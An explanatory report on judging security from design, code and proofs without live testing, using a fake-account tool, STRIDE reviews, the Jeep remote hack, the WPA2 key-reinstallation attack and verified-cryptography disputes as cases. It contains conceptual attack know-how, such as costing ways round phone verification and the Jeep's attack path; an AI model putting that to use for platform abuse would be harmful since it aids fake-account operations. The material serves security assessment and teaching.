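# Security assessment without live testing: what it can show and how to state its limits

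## What an assessment without live testing is, and what "effective" means

A security assessment is a judgement about how well a system, tool or procedure meets a security goal. An assessor can base it on live testing or on study, which includes reading the design documents and code, questioning the people who built the system, tool or procedure, and comparing what she learns with what she knows about where it would run. Often she can only use study, because the law, research ethics or the owner of the real system rules out a live test.

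An evaluator might receive the source code of a tool that automatically opens accounts on a social network under invented names and posts from them. She knows the network's published rules and what the company has said publicly about its defences, but she may not run the tool on the network. Her client wants to know whether it would work there.

People in several fields face a version of this question. A vulnerability researcher finds a flaw in a product's code but has no permission to attack the firms that use the product. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's safeguards without staging a fraud to test them. An AI red team (a group that tries to make an AI model misbehave to show its developer how it can fail) gets a model to write something like the fake-account program, and must then say how much harm the program could do. Government evaluators have the same problem with other organizations'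 models and platforms.

The evaluator's answer will be a *design-level assessment*, a judgement about a system's security or effect that she makes from its design, code or documentation and from knowledge of where it would run, without running it there. She does not have a *live test*, which is a trial against the deployed system with its real configuration, defences and users. A middle course is to build a *replica*, a copy or reconstruction of part of a system, and test that without touching the original. The *platform* is the environment in which the assessed system would have to work, here a social network, in other cases a company network or an aircraft.

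A *threat model* is a statement of what the defender protects, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. For the social network, it might be "We protect our users from people who can pay for many phone numbers but have no accomplice on our staff." The *attack surface* is every point where an outsider can send input to the system, such as the sign-up page, the mobile app and the help desk. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that could let someone break a security rule, and an *exploit* is a working procedure that uses the vulnerability to break it. The client is asking whether the fake-account program is an exploit or only an attempt at one.

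KV, a columnist who answers readers' letters in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes white-box security reviews, in which reviewers have nearly full access to code and design documents, from black-box reviews, in which they see only what an ordinary user sees. The evaluator has a white-box view of the tool but something close to a black-box view of the platform, and the answer depends on both.

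Leaving out live testing weakens a security assessment, though not in every respect. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) distinguish testing, which means exercising a system to compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour, from examination, which means inspecting and studying it. They write that testing can give the more accurate picture, but that it can also halt the system, and that testers usually face time limits that attackers do not. They also judge testing less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. A tester who finds one way in has no particular reason to notice others that the policy allows.

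### Running is one thing, effectiveness another

*Effectiveness* means how often and how fully a system achieves its purpose in the real environment, as distinct from whether it can run at all. Medicine, weapons testing and auditing each make this distinction in their own terms, and each version adds something the evaluator needs.

The medical version comes from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, explains that efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, effectiveness is the extent to which it does so in usual practice, and efficiency is its effect in relation to the resources it consumes. Haynes adds that almost all clinical trials assess efficacy. They typically select patients who have a careful diagnosis, no other serious illness and a good chance of following the treatment. A trial of the fake-account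 tool on a replica is rather like these trials, because the evaluator has chosen favourable conditions. Efficiency matters here too, since an operator whose accounts cost more than they bring in will give up, however well the program works.

The National Academies' *Glossary and Acronyms* for US defence procurement defines operational effectiveness as the capability to perform a mission in the operational environment and "in the face of the expected threat, including countermeasures". It distinguishes developmental testing, which determines if and how a system works, from operational testing, which assesses when and where it will work. *Mission Focused Evaluation*, guidance from the US Defense Department's office for operational testing (DOT&E), adds that the system has to support the mission in the hands of representative operators. The office wants developmental testers to build in as much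 realism as they can, but it still insists on the operational test afterwards. An evaluator could easily forget to ask who will be running the tool. She may be a better programmer than the people who would buy it, or worse than they are at running fake accounts.

Auditing makes the distinction that best fits an assessor who cannot test live systems. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has auditors test a control's *design effectiveness* by asking whether it would meet its objectives if competent and authorised people operated it as prescribed. They test its *operating effectiveness* by finding out whether it operates as designed and whether the person in charge of it has the necessary authority and competence. To test the design, it is ordinarily enough to follow a transaction through the company by asking questions, observing and inspecting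 documents. For operation, the standard adds a stronger procedure, in which the auditor performs the control again. A finding of design effectiveness is therefore conditional on competent and authorised people operating the control as prescribed. A design-level assessment can support a conditional finding of this kind, but calling a control "effective" without stating the condition claims more.

### From "can be built" to "works at scale"

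"It would work" is at least six claims. Engineers who write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a piece of software has some property, deal with a broad claim by splitting it. In the scheme of *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a claim divides into sub-claims, and an argument ties each sub-claim to its own evidence, along with the conditions and assumptions on which the argument depends. For the fake-account tool the split goes like this:

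1. **It can be built.** Someone with the skill and money in question could produce the program. Finished code settles this. From a paper design the evaluator has to judge whether the parts exist and fit together.
2. **It runs.** The program starts and carries out its steps without crashing. She can check this on her own computer.
3. **It reaches the target.** Its requests arrive at the network's sign-up service in a form that the service accepts. Public documentation takes her some of the way, provided the company has kept it up to date.
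4. **It gets past the defences in place.** The company's checks let the accounts through and leave them standing.
5. **It has the intended effect.** Real people see the posts and react as the operator hoped.
6. **It keeps working** when the operator repeats it, at scale, against people who respond. The company's staff notice a pattern and change the checks, and the operator changes the program in turn.

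She can establish the first claim from the design, confirm the second at her desk, and settle part of the third without live testing. The remaining claims depend on which checks the deployed platform has switched on, at what thresholds, how quickly its staff react, and what its users care about. The code contains none of this information, but she can derive conditional statements from it, for example that the program passes if the only check at sign-up is a confirmed e-mail address.

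A negative answer needs less evidence. If every new account needs a confirmed phone number and the program cannot supply one, this version fails at the defences, and she can say so without a live test. The PCAOB makes the same point about audits, where concluding that a control is not operating effectively generally takes less evidence than concluding that it is. But a published rule is only the company's statement of what it requires, which is weaker evidence of what its servers enforce. If the company asks for the phone number only when something else looks suspicious, her negative answer is wrong.

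Investigators of real operations also analyze them as chains. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides an attacker's work into ten phases, or links, from acquiring assets such as e-mail addresses and accounts to keeping an operation alive. It argues that breaking any single link can disrupt at least part of the operation. The scheme covers only activity that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence. The six claims above are open to much more doubt because they concern a tool nobody has yet seen in use. If the tool works only when all six claims hold, a single false claim also defeats it, so its chance of working is no higher than the chance that the least likely claim is true.

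They define "engagement" as any attempt to interact with people outside the operation, whether or not it succeeds. Their example is Spamouflage, a Chinese network whose posts typically drew no reaction from anyone outside the operation. The fact that accounts exist and post is therefore poor evidence that an operation had its intended effect. They also point out that social media companies have a more consistent view of the infrastructure behind operations on their own platforms, while outside researchers have a more consistent view of behaviour across many platforms. The company therefore holds most of the facts needed to determine whether the tool gets past the defences.

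When the evaluator cannot get those facts, she has to make assumptions, and it is better to write them down. In *Assumption-Driven Design*, Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw (2018) describe a practice from their work reviewing systems at the US National Security Agency. They define an assumption as an assertion about the system that is either valid or invalid. Because its validity may be hard to determine, the analyst gives it a confidence level, such as low, medium or high. They trace the idea to the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology of the 1970s, in which a tester guessed where the designers had assumed too much and then tested whether the supposed flaw was real. A design-level assessment can identify possible flaws this way, but it does not include the testing.

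In this report, *likelihood* is how probable the assessor judges an outcome to be, and *confidence* is how good she thinks the evidence for that judgement is. The evaluator may think it likely that the tool would open accounts but have low confidence in that judgement, because what she knows about the sign-up checks comes from a help page.

### Possible, impossible, unlikely

One example is enough to prove some claims, such as that a program can open an account on the network. But even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that the program cannot get past the network's defences, because the next attempt, or the next version, might succeed.

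Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains this asymmetry. A successful attack shows that a system will not avoid bad outcomes, but no observation can show that a system will avoid them, since the attack that breaks it may not have happened yet. More generally, a claim that something will happen, with no date attached, can come true but can never turn out false. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do. On that view, "secure" means that nobody has refuted the claim so far.

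A proof can establish security only under assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. Herley notes that a successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation will ever correct a wrong assumption that they can. An evaluator who assumes that the operators of the fake-account tool have unlimited money and patience may be making the second kind of error, and may go on overstating the danger for years. Herley and van Oorschot add, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, that people can find out how well a model matches reality only by observation.

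It is also a mistake to assume that an attack will happen just because it can. Few people would dispute that a determined attacker can guess a short password, but Herley reports using a six-character lowercase one at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

"Unlikely" is a claim about a rate, and so is "effective." One surviving account shows that the tool can beat the checks but gives almost no indication of how often it does. Repeated trials narrow the estimate but never make it certain, and they apply only to the conditions in which they took place. The evaluator can at least replace "the tool is ineffective," which could stay unresolved forever, with a narrower claim that can be tested by a known date, such as "the company will remove most of the accounts that this version opens this month within a week."

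Where the example comes from also matters. If the program opens an account on a replica, this proves only that it can open accounts on the replica. Applying the result to the network requires a further argument about *external validity*, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

### The kinds of evidence

The table runs from evidence on paper to the record of real attacks. It uses three more terms. A *test range* is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. *Uplift* is how much a given tool improves a person's success at a task. A *base rate* is how common an outcome is in a whole class of cases, before considering anything specific to the case at hand.

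| Kind of evidence | What the assessor works from | Where it bears on "it would work" |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Architecture documents, code, interviews | Whether the thing can be built and run; conditional statements about the rest |
| Mathematical proof | A formal model with stated assumptions | Whether a defence holds against every attack that the model covers |
| Scored prediction | Forecasts, checked against what attackers later did | Whether judgements made in advance deserve trust |
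| Disputed case | A finding from analysis or a partial copy, which the system's owner contests | Whether the attack reaches the target and gets past the defences in place |
| Controlled experiment | A test range, or people working with and without the tool | Whether the attack succeeds in the copy; uplift |
| Live test | The real system, with permission | The defences in place and the immediate effect, at the time of the test |
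| Record of real attacks | Incidents that defenders or victims noticed | Intended effect, repetition and scale; base rates |

The methods are ordered by how close they are to the real environment, not from weakest to strongest. A proof covers every input within its model, while a live test covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

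## Design review: judging a system from its architecture

A design review examines a system's drawings and documents rather than the running system. In security, it usually takes the form of *threat modelling*. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the systematic identification of security and privacy threats from "design-level abstractions of a system". A reviewer can do this before anyone has written any code.

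The best-known procedure is STRIDE, a Microsoft technique named after the initials of six kinds of threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, divides it into four steps. The reviewer draws the system, matches each part of the drawing to the kinds of threat it is open to, works out concrete threats using a checklist, and writes them up. She can also use the drawing to build an attack tree and compare attack surfaces.

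### A sign-up service on paper

Suppose the social network asks a reviewer to look at its plans for a new sign-up service. A person fills in a form in the app, and the service passes the phone number to an outside company, which texts a code to it. If the person enters the code correctly, the service writes a new record into the account database. Help-desk employees have a separate tool for opening accounts for people whose phones don't work.

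The reviewer first turns this into a *data-flow diagram*, which has four kinds of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that interact with the system, here the new user, the text-message company and the help-desk employee. Processes are the programs that do the work (the sign-up service and the help-desk tool), data stores hold information (the account database), and data flows are the arrows between elements, of which this system has six. The diagram gives her a list of the system's parts and the ways into it. To rely on it, she has to assume that the company will build what it has drawn. If a developer adds a page for testing and forgets to remove it, the diagram won't show it.

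Then she marks the *trust boundaries*, the places where data passes between something the company controls and something it doesn't. The new user's form crosses one, and so does the exchange with the text-message company. Whether the help-desk employee's typing crosses one depends on the threat model. The network's threat model assumes that attackers have no accomplice on the staff, so employees are inside the boundary. She looks hardest at the places where data crosses a boundary, on the assumption that everyone inside is honest and that nobody has broken into their computers.

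At each crossing she goes through the six STRIDE categories:

| Category | What the attacker does | Example at sign-up | Elements open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes as another user or program | Signs up as a real person, with her name and photograph | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without authority | Alters a request so that the service treats an unconfirmed number as confirmed | Processes, data stores, data flows |
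| Repudiation | Does something and can later deny it | Denies opening the accounts, and the company has no log to show otherwise | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Obtains information meant for others | Uses the form to find out which phone numbers already have accounts | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable to its users | Floods the service with requests so that nobody else can join | Processes, data stores, data flows |
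| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the system reserves for others | Reaches the help-desk tool from an ordinary account | Processes |

In the version that Scandariato and colleagues describe, the reviewer applies the categories to every element, not just the crossings. This small system has three external entities with two categories each, two processes with six each, and one data store and six data flows with three each, which makes 39 combinations. The checklist, a set of twelve *threat trees*, then breaks each combination down further. Each tree branches from a general threat, such as spoofing, into specific ways to carry it out.

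The reviewer uses her assumptions to rule out some of the threats. For example, the threat of an attacker inserting himself into an encrypted connection matters only if the designers have encrypted the connection, since he can listen to an unencrypted one without doing so. Each assumption saves work, but a false one can rule out a real threat before anyone has considered it. This is a good reason to give every assumption a confidence level, as Loscocco and colleagues do.

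A bigger gap is that no row in the table clearly fits the operator of the fake-account tool. He rents a thousand phone numbers, opens a thousand accounts under invented names, and fills in every form as the designers intended. Most of the categories concern people who get at something they shouldn't, but he is abusing a service that anyone may use. A reviewer could list him under spoofing, though the fit is poor because he isn't impersonating anyone real. A reviewer who relies on a list of categories is assuming that it includes the harm in question.

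An *attack tree* can identify this kind of attack because the reviewer starts from the attacker's goal. She writes the goal at the top ("open a fake account") and beneath it the different ways to reach it, any one of which is enough. Under each way she lists the steps, all of which the attacker needs. If she can estimate the cost of each step, she adds up the costs for each way and finds the cheapest. Suppose a rented phone number costs 20 cents and reading the verification code automatically costs 5 cents, while persuading a help-desk employee to open an account takes five dollars' worth of somebody's time. The cheapest way costs 25 cents. If the company blocks rented numbers and an accepted number costs ten dollars, the cost of a fake account rises only to five dollars, because the attacker will turn to the help desk.

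These prices are invented, and a reviewer's own prices may not be much better. The tree shows her which way in the attacker will probably prefer, provided she has thought of every way in and priced each one correctly. A way in that she missed can only make the attack cheaper than she thinks. Scandariato and colleagues mention an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students used attack trees and misuse cases, a method in which reviewers brainstorm ways to abuse each function. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre didn't check whether the threats were correct.

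The reviewer can also compare the attack surfaces of different designs. A version without the help-desk tool has fewer points at which an outsider, or someone who has fooled an employee, can send input. Besides counting these points, she considers how many people can reach each one and how much code handles what they send. A field for a photograph, which a program has to decode, gives an attacker much more to work with than a field for a six-digit code. The comparison shows which design exposes more, but that design is easier to break into only if flaws are about equally common in all the exposed code. This assumption may not hold if a careful team wrote some of the code.

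### How many of the threats reviewers find

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science, over three years of the same course. In the first two years, ten teams used about 50 pages of documentation to review a system for publishing newspapers online, or a part of it of their choice. Their instructors told them to assume that the system had no logins or access controls, no logs and no encryption on its links. After three lectures and a four-hour lab session, the teams had about ten days to finish.

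Scandariato and Wuyts then marked the reports independently, and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They accepted a threat as correct if it matched an entry in the STRIDE checklist, applied under the assumptions and came with a realistic description. From the marks they calculated two numbers:

- *Precision* is the share of reported threats that were right, or correct ÷ (correct + incorrect).
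- *Recall* is the share of applicable threats that the team found, or correct ÷ (correct + overlooked).

The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. Teams took about 33 minutes to find each correct threat, not counting the time to write it up.

One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall drops to about 0.29. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it reported, and they had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. In the third year, four teams added logins and access controls to the system before reviewing it. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and they did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31, though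 only one person marked their reports.

The students were novices, and experienced reviewers may well do better. But the students had more training than was standard at Microsoft, where most practitioners reportedly had two hours at most. I think the marking scheme is a bigger reason than the students' inexperience to be cautious about treating the numbers as a measure of security in general.

In this study, a threat counted as "real" if it was on Microsoft's checklist and two experts thought it applied. Nobody attacked the newspaper system. A workable attack that wasn't on the checklist would have counted as a mistake if a team had proposed it. The recall of 0.36 therefore covers only the checklist threats that the experts thought applied, and recall of the attacks that would succeed against the finished system could be higher or lower.

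Someone who reads a review like these can give some weight to each threat on the list, since about four in five were sound, but very little to a threat's absence, since reviewers typically overlook nearly two-thirds of the threats they are looking for. A statement such as "The reviewers found no way to reach the database" is therefore weak reassurance.

The exercise still seems to have helped the students. Before it, the third-year teams assumed that some form of login existed. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues treat this observation as preliminary because they had few teams and little control over other influences.

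Researchers have also begun to score language models on part of this work. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how accurately five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned threats against 5G mobile networks to STRIDE categories. The best accuracy was 72%, but much stronger models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares general models with ones trained on telecommunications and security data, using six threats that together cover all six categories. In both studies the models received the threats to classify, so even a perfect score would not show what share of a system's threats a model could find from its documentation.

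### Ranking cars from their documentation

Reviewers can use the same kind of reasoning to rank systems. *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) compares 21 car models, using information mostly from manufacturers' technical information sites.

A modern car contains between 20 and 100 small computers, which exchange messages over internal networks. Some receive signals from outside, for instance through Bluetooth or a mobile phone connection, and others control the brakes and steering. Valasek and Miller argued that to control a car remotely, an attacker generally has to take over a computer that receives outside signals, get messages from it to a computer that controls the car's movement, and make that second computer do something dangerous. They couldn't determine from documents how hard these stages would be, so for each one they examined information that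 the documents did contain.

They assessed remote access by examining the attack surface. A tyre-pressure receiver has a range of about a metre and handles little data. Bluetooth reaches about ten metres and depends on a large, complicated body of code, while a mobile phone link works wherever the car has coverage. They then checked whether an attack could move through the car by looking at whether the computers with outside contact shared a network with the brakes and steering. For the physical effect, they listed computer-controlled features such as automatic parking, reasoning that attackers can more easily misuse a steering computer that already acts on messages.

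"A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces" (2014) rated 20 cars in three categories, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses, with more pluses for cars that looked easier to attack. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was the only car with two pluses in all three categories, and it topped the "most hackable" list, ahead of the 2015 Cadillac Escalade and the 2014 Infiniti Q50. The "least hackable" cars were the 2014 Dodge Viper, Audi A8 and Honda Accord.

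Which cars rank second and third, below the Jeep, depends on how much weight each column gets. If each plus adds one point and each minus subtracts one, the Escalade and the Q50 each score 4, but so do the 2010 and 2014 Toyota Prius, which aren't on the list.

Valasek and Miller called attack surface a proxy for how susceptible a car is to remote access, because susceptibility also depends on whether the code has flaws. They warned that the worst-looking car might be quite secure if its programmers had done very good work, and that the best-looking one might be trivially easy to exploit. In six of the fourteen newest models, at least one computer with outside contact was not separated from one that controlled movement. They couldn't say how much separate networks would hinder an attacker in the others, because they didn't have all of the cars. Boeing and an outside researcher later disagreed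 about much the same question on the 787. Cars.com reported the lists in *cyber security experts name most hackable cars* (2014), along with Valasek and Miller's clarification that they hadn't hacked the vehicles.

The survey did involve some testing. Valasek and Miller already knew the 2010 Prius from an earlier project. They also printed the result of a scan of the Wi-Fi hotspot in a Jeep Cherokee, the car at the top of the list, so they had at least some contact with it. The scan showed two open ports, which are places where a program would accept connections, and one of them turned out to be the way into the car.

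### The attack on the Jeep

The following year, Valasek and Miller took control of a Jeep remotely. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), they explain that they chose it because it seemed to put fewer obstacles in an attacker's way, which they thought gave them the best chance of success. "Even more importantly", it had all the features they wanted and fitted their budget. They weren't claiming that other manufacturers' cars were more secure. According to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*, they spent a year on the work and tried several approaches.

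The survey was right about the Jeep's exposure, but the car's documents didn't show how the phone company, Sprint, ran its network, and that determined whether an attacker could reach the car from far away. A program in the radio unit would carry out commands from anyone who could reach it, without a password. At first Valasek and Miller could reach it only over the car's Wi-Fi, which has a range of about 32 metres and which owners had to pay extra for. They assumed that Sprint would block connections between one customer's device and another's, and bought miniature phone masts to get round the block. In fact, any device on Sprint's network could reach any other in the country, and Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St. Louis.

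Sending messages over the car's two main internal networks was harder than the diagram suggested. The radio's main processor couldn't do it directly, so Valasek and Miller had to reprogram a separate chip that could. They had expected control of the radio to give them access to both networks because the diagram showed the radio connected to both.

It was also harder to take physical control of the Jeep than its two pluses implied. In a Prius, the pair had applied the brakes by flooding the network with false messages. In the Jeep, when real and false messages conflicted, the brake computer switched off collision prevention instead. The pair got round a similar check on the steering by first silencing the parking computer, but this worked only at low speed. The survey had listed the Jeep's features, but the pair discovered these safety checks only when they tried to misuse those features.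 CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes notices about software flaws, judged that the safety systems mitigate but do not completely prevent such an attack.

The survey had identified a real attack path, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But this doesn't show that the ranking was right. To test the ranking, someone would have to attack cars from the top, middle and bottom of the list with the same skill, time and money, and see whether the ones at the top were compromised sooner. Valasek and Miller spent a year on the Jeep and reported no comparable effort on the Escalade or the Accord.

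Their success was likely if the ranking was informative, but also if two experts, given a year, could break into almost any connected car. The second explanation is plausible, since university researchers had already attacked a different car remotely in 2011. Suppose the chance of success with the Jeep was 90% if the ranking was informative and 80% if it was worthless. Success would then multiply the odds that the ranking was informative by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which is hardly any support.

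The Dodge Viper shows why Valasek and Miller were wrong to merge three ratings into one list. The 2014 Viper ranked first on their "least hackable" list, but when they scanned Sprint's network for cars with the same open port, it was among the models that seemed vulnerable. NHTSA (2015), the US road-safety regulator, lists Vipers from 2013 to 2015 in the recall. Valasek and Miller didn't try to exploit the Vipers, and their survey had given the 2014 model two pluses for attack surface. It ranked well because of its network layout and its lack of computer-controlled features, so it may be hard to steer remotely. But a driver who read that her car was among the least hackable had no reason to suspect that strangers could connect to its radio.

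### What a reviewer can claim

Valasek and Miller had good grounds for saying that the Jeep's radio accepted outside signals and shared a network with the brakes, because both are facts about the design that anyone with the manufacturer's documents could check. The reviewer of the sign-up service can say just as confidently that anyone with the app can send the service a form, and that the service passes phone numbers to an outside company. Such claims about exposure hold as long as the company builds the system as designed.

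A reviewer can also report missing barriers. "Nothing in this design stops one person from using a thousand phone numbers" is a statement about the documents, and it gives the company something to fix. It is harder to claim that a barrier on the diagram will work. Valasek and Miller point out that a gateway between two car networks has to let some messages through, and that an attacker may be able to trick it or take it over.

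A review can help decide what to test even when it isn't accurate enough to settle anything. Valasek and Miller used their survey to choose a target, which didn't require ranking all 21 cars correctly. A company with money for one test can likewise send its testers to the entry point that the most people can reach, or to the assumption the reviewer trusts least. It should keep some of the money for parts the reviewer didn't flag, given how much the students overlooked.

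A reviewer can't get a success rate from a design, because a rate is successes divided by attempts and a design review involves no attempts. The Jeep's six pluses couldn't show whether one attacker in ten or one in ten thousand would manage to take it over, or how many would try. In its *Statement* on the recall, Fiat Chrysler (now part of Stellantis) reported no known injuries, accidents or complaints from hacking apart from the researchers' demonstration. The company had an interest in saying so, but a car can be open to attack for years without anyone attacking it.

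The evaluator of the fake-account tool can likewise say what to test first, such as the phone check and any limit on accounts per device, but she can't say what share of the accounts would still be active after a week.

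## Mathematical proof: what it guarantees and what it assumes

A mathematical proof covers every case within its scope, including cases that design reviewers can miss because they didn't think of them. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to prove that parts of the code supplied with the Rust programming language are free of certain memory errors. The effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, but it proved that the functions it covered contain none of these errors, where previously people could say only that they hadn't found any.

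A security proof combines a model of the system, an attacker with stated powers, and a property that the attacker must not be able to break. Marcel Böhme, who wrote *Guarantees in Security*, stresses that the guarantee extends only to the stated properties, in the stated model, under the stated assumptions. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, give a simple example of a property:

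*For every user, key and time t₁: if the user installs the key at t₁, there is no time t₂ at which the attacker knows the key.*

The attacker in the model controls the whole network, so she can read every message and send anything to anyone. A program called Tamarin then tries to prove that no sequence of steps in the model makes the security claim false.

### Three ways to break a proved system

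Even if the social network proves that its sign-up service never opens two accounts for the same phone number, the operator of the fake-account tool could still succeed.

He could do it without contradicting the proof by using each of his thousand rented numbers once, because the property the company proved, though true, was not the one it needed.

An attacker could also go through something the model left out, such as the help desk. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, had a gap of this kind. Böhme recounts that researchers proved seL4 kept information confidential, and four years later the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long the processor took. Böhme treats this as a missing property, that running time must not depend on secrets, but it is just as reasonable to say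 that the model left out time. The two kinds of failure overlap because nobody can state a property about timing in a model that leaves out time.

Finally, the running code may differ from the model. For example, the deployed service might skip the phone check whenever the database is slow. The tools can introduce differences too. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, which translates Rust programs into a language for proving things about them, and reports three classes of gap between the original program and the translation. Where such a gap exists, the proof is about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

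### The Wi-Fi handshake

The WPA2 protocol encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (usually the router) in the *four-way handshake*. Both devices already hold a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They use the first two messages to exchange random numbers, and each computes the same new session key from these numbers and the secret. After the third message, the laptop *installs* the session key, meaning it starts encrypting with it, and sends the fourth message to confirm.

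Researchers formally analysed this handshake in 2005 and judged it secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to defeat the encryption without learning the password.

The 2005 result was still correct. According to Vanhoef's white paper of the same name, the proofs established that the session key stays private and that the laptop and the access point confirm each other's identity. Both properties still hold during the attack. The attacker doesn't learn the session key, and she can't impersonate either device because she can't forge handshake messages. But the proofs did not model when a device should install the key.

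This matters because of how the encryption works. The laptop gives every packet a number, called a *nonce* because the laptop should use it only once with a given key. From the key and the nonce it computes a stream of bits, S, and combines this with the message P to get the encrypted text, C = P ⊕ S. (The symbol ⊕ means that two bits give 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.) If the laptop encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, then

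C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

The secret stream has cancelled out, so an eavesdropper who can guess one message can work out the other without knowing the key.

Installing a key resets the packet count to its starting value, which is harmless if it happens once per key. But wireless networks lose messages, so the access point repeats the third message if it gets no reply. A laptop that follows the standard accepts the repeat, installs the same key again and resets the count. An attacker between the two devices can cause this deliberately.

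Researchers had also proved that CCMP, the most widely used of WPA2's encryption methods, is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. This proof and the handshake proof were both sound, but nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition. The gap was easy to overlook because the original standard described how a device should process certain handshake messages but not when.

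Vanhoef's tests on real devices found some less vulnerable than the standard and others more vulnerable. The Windows and iOS versions he tested violated the standard by rejecting the repeated third message, which protected them from this attack (though not from a similar one on the keys for group traffic). A Wi-Fi program common on Linux, and used in modified form on Android, installed an all-zero key in place of the negotiated one, which stayed secret but was no longer in use.

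Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures but argued only informally that they would work. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure, and in 2018 the pair bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes the group keys, a power-saving sleep mode and the encryption itself. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce, whereas models of this kind usually treat encryption as perfect. The known attacks appeared in the model when the countermeasures were left out. After adding certain later countermeasures, Cremers and colleagues could prove that the session and group keys stay secret and that the four-way handshake authenticates the devices.

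The known attacks reappear in this model, which shows that it includes at least the mechanisms those attacks relied on. That is a good reason to trust it more than its predecessors. The proof still concerns the design of WPA2 and not the software in any particular router.

### Flaws in verified software

Some programmers prove properties of the code itself, which removes much of the gap between model and program. They write a *specification*, a precise mathematical description of what the code should compute, and use a proof tool to check the code against it.

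In February 2026, a dispute broke out over how much Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, had achieved with mathematical proof. The critic was Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which sells security services. His paper *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen flaws in two of Cryspen's libraries, nine in code that Cryspen had not verified and four in specifications and proofs. The table includes five of the nine and all four of the others. Its last row comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. ML-KEM and FrodoKEM are methods for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a method for digital signatures.

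| Flaw | What was wrong | Inside the proof's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A message counter returns to zero, so nonces repeat | Running code | Outside |
| A mandatory check on incoming keys is missing | Running code | Outside |
| A byte-order error makes decryption fail in the Signal messaging app | Running code | Outside |
| Two departures from the ML-DSA standard | Running code | Outside |
| Wrong constant for expanding compressed numbers in ML-KEM | Specification | Inside |
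| Missing conversion step in ML-KEM encryption | Specification | Inside |
| A statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Proof | Inside, but the tool skipped it by default |
| Wrong description of a multiplication in ML-DSA | Specification | Inside, as an assumption of other proofs |
| FrodoKEM encodes two bits per number at every security level | Specification and running code | Inside |

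Cryspen's specification uses the wrong rounding constant. To expand a compressed number x of d bits, the ML-KEM standard multiplies it by 3329, adds half of 2^d, divides by 2^d and rounds down. The specification adds 1664 instead, whatever the value of d. For d = 1 and x = 0, the correct answer is 0 but the specification gives 832, and a single disagreement like this is enough to make the specification wrong. The two formulas do agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs for d = 11, so Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) overstates the error when it claims that they disagree on every input at all five sizes it lists.

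The running code had the right formula. Nobody noticed the mismatch because Cryspen had configured the tool to accept the proof connecting the code to the specification without checking it.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) had written on Cryspen's behalf that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Whether the four flaws refute this claim depends on what counts as verified code. All four were in specifications and proofs, so they don't show that verified code gave a wrong answer. But Symbolic Software points out that Cryspen's documentation listed the module with the 12-bit error as fully verified, and says that no automated check in the project ever ran that proof. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. These two accounts can't both be right, and others can check them because the code is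 public. Cryspen has accepted some of the criticism of its unverified code. In a security notice, Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the flaws it fixed.

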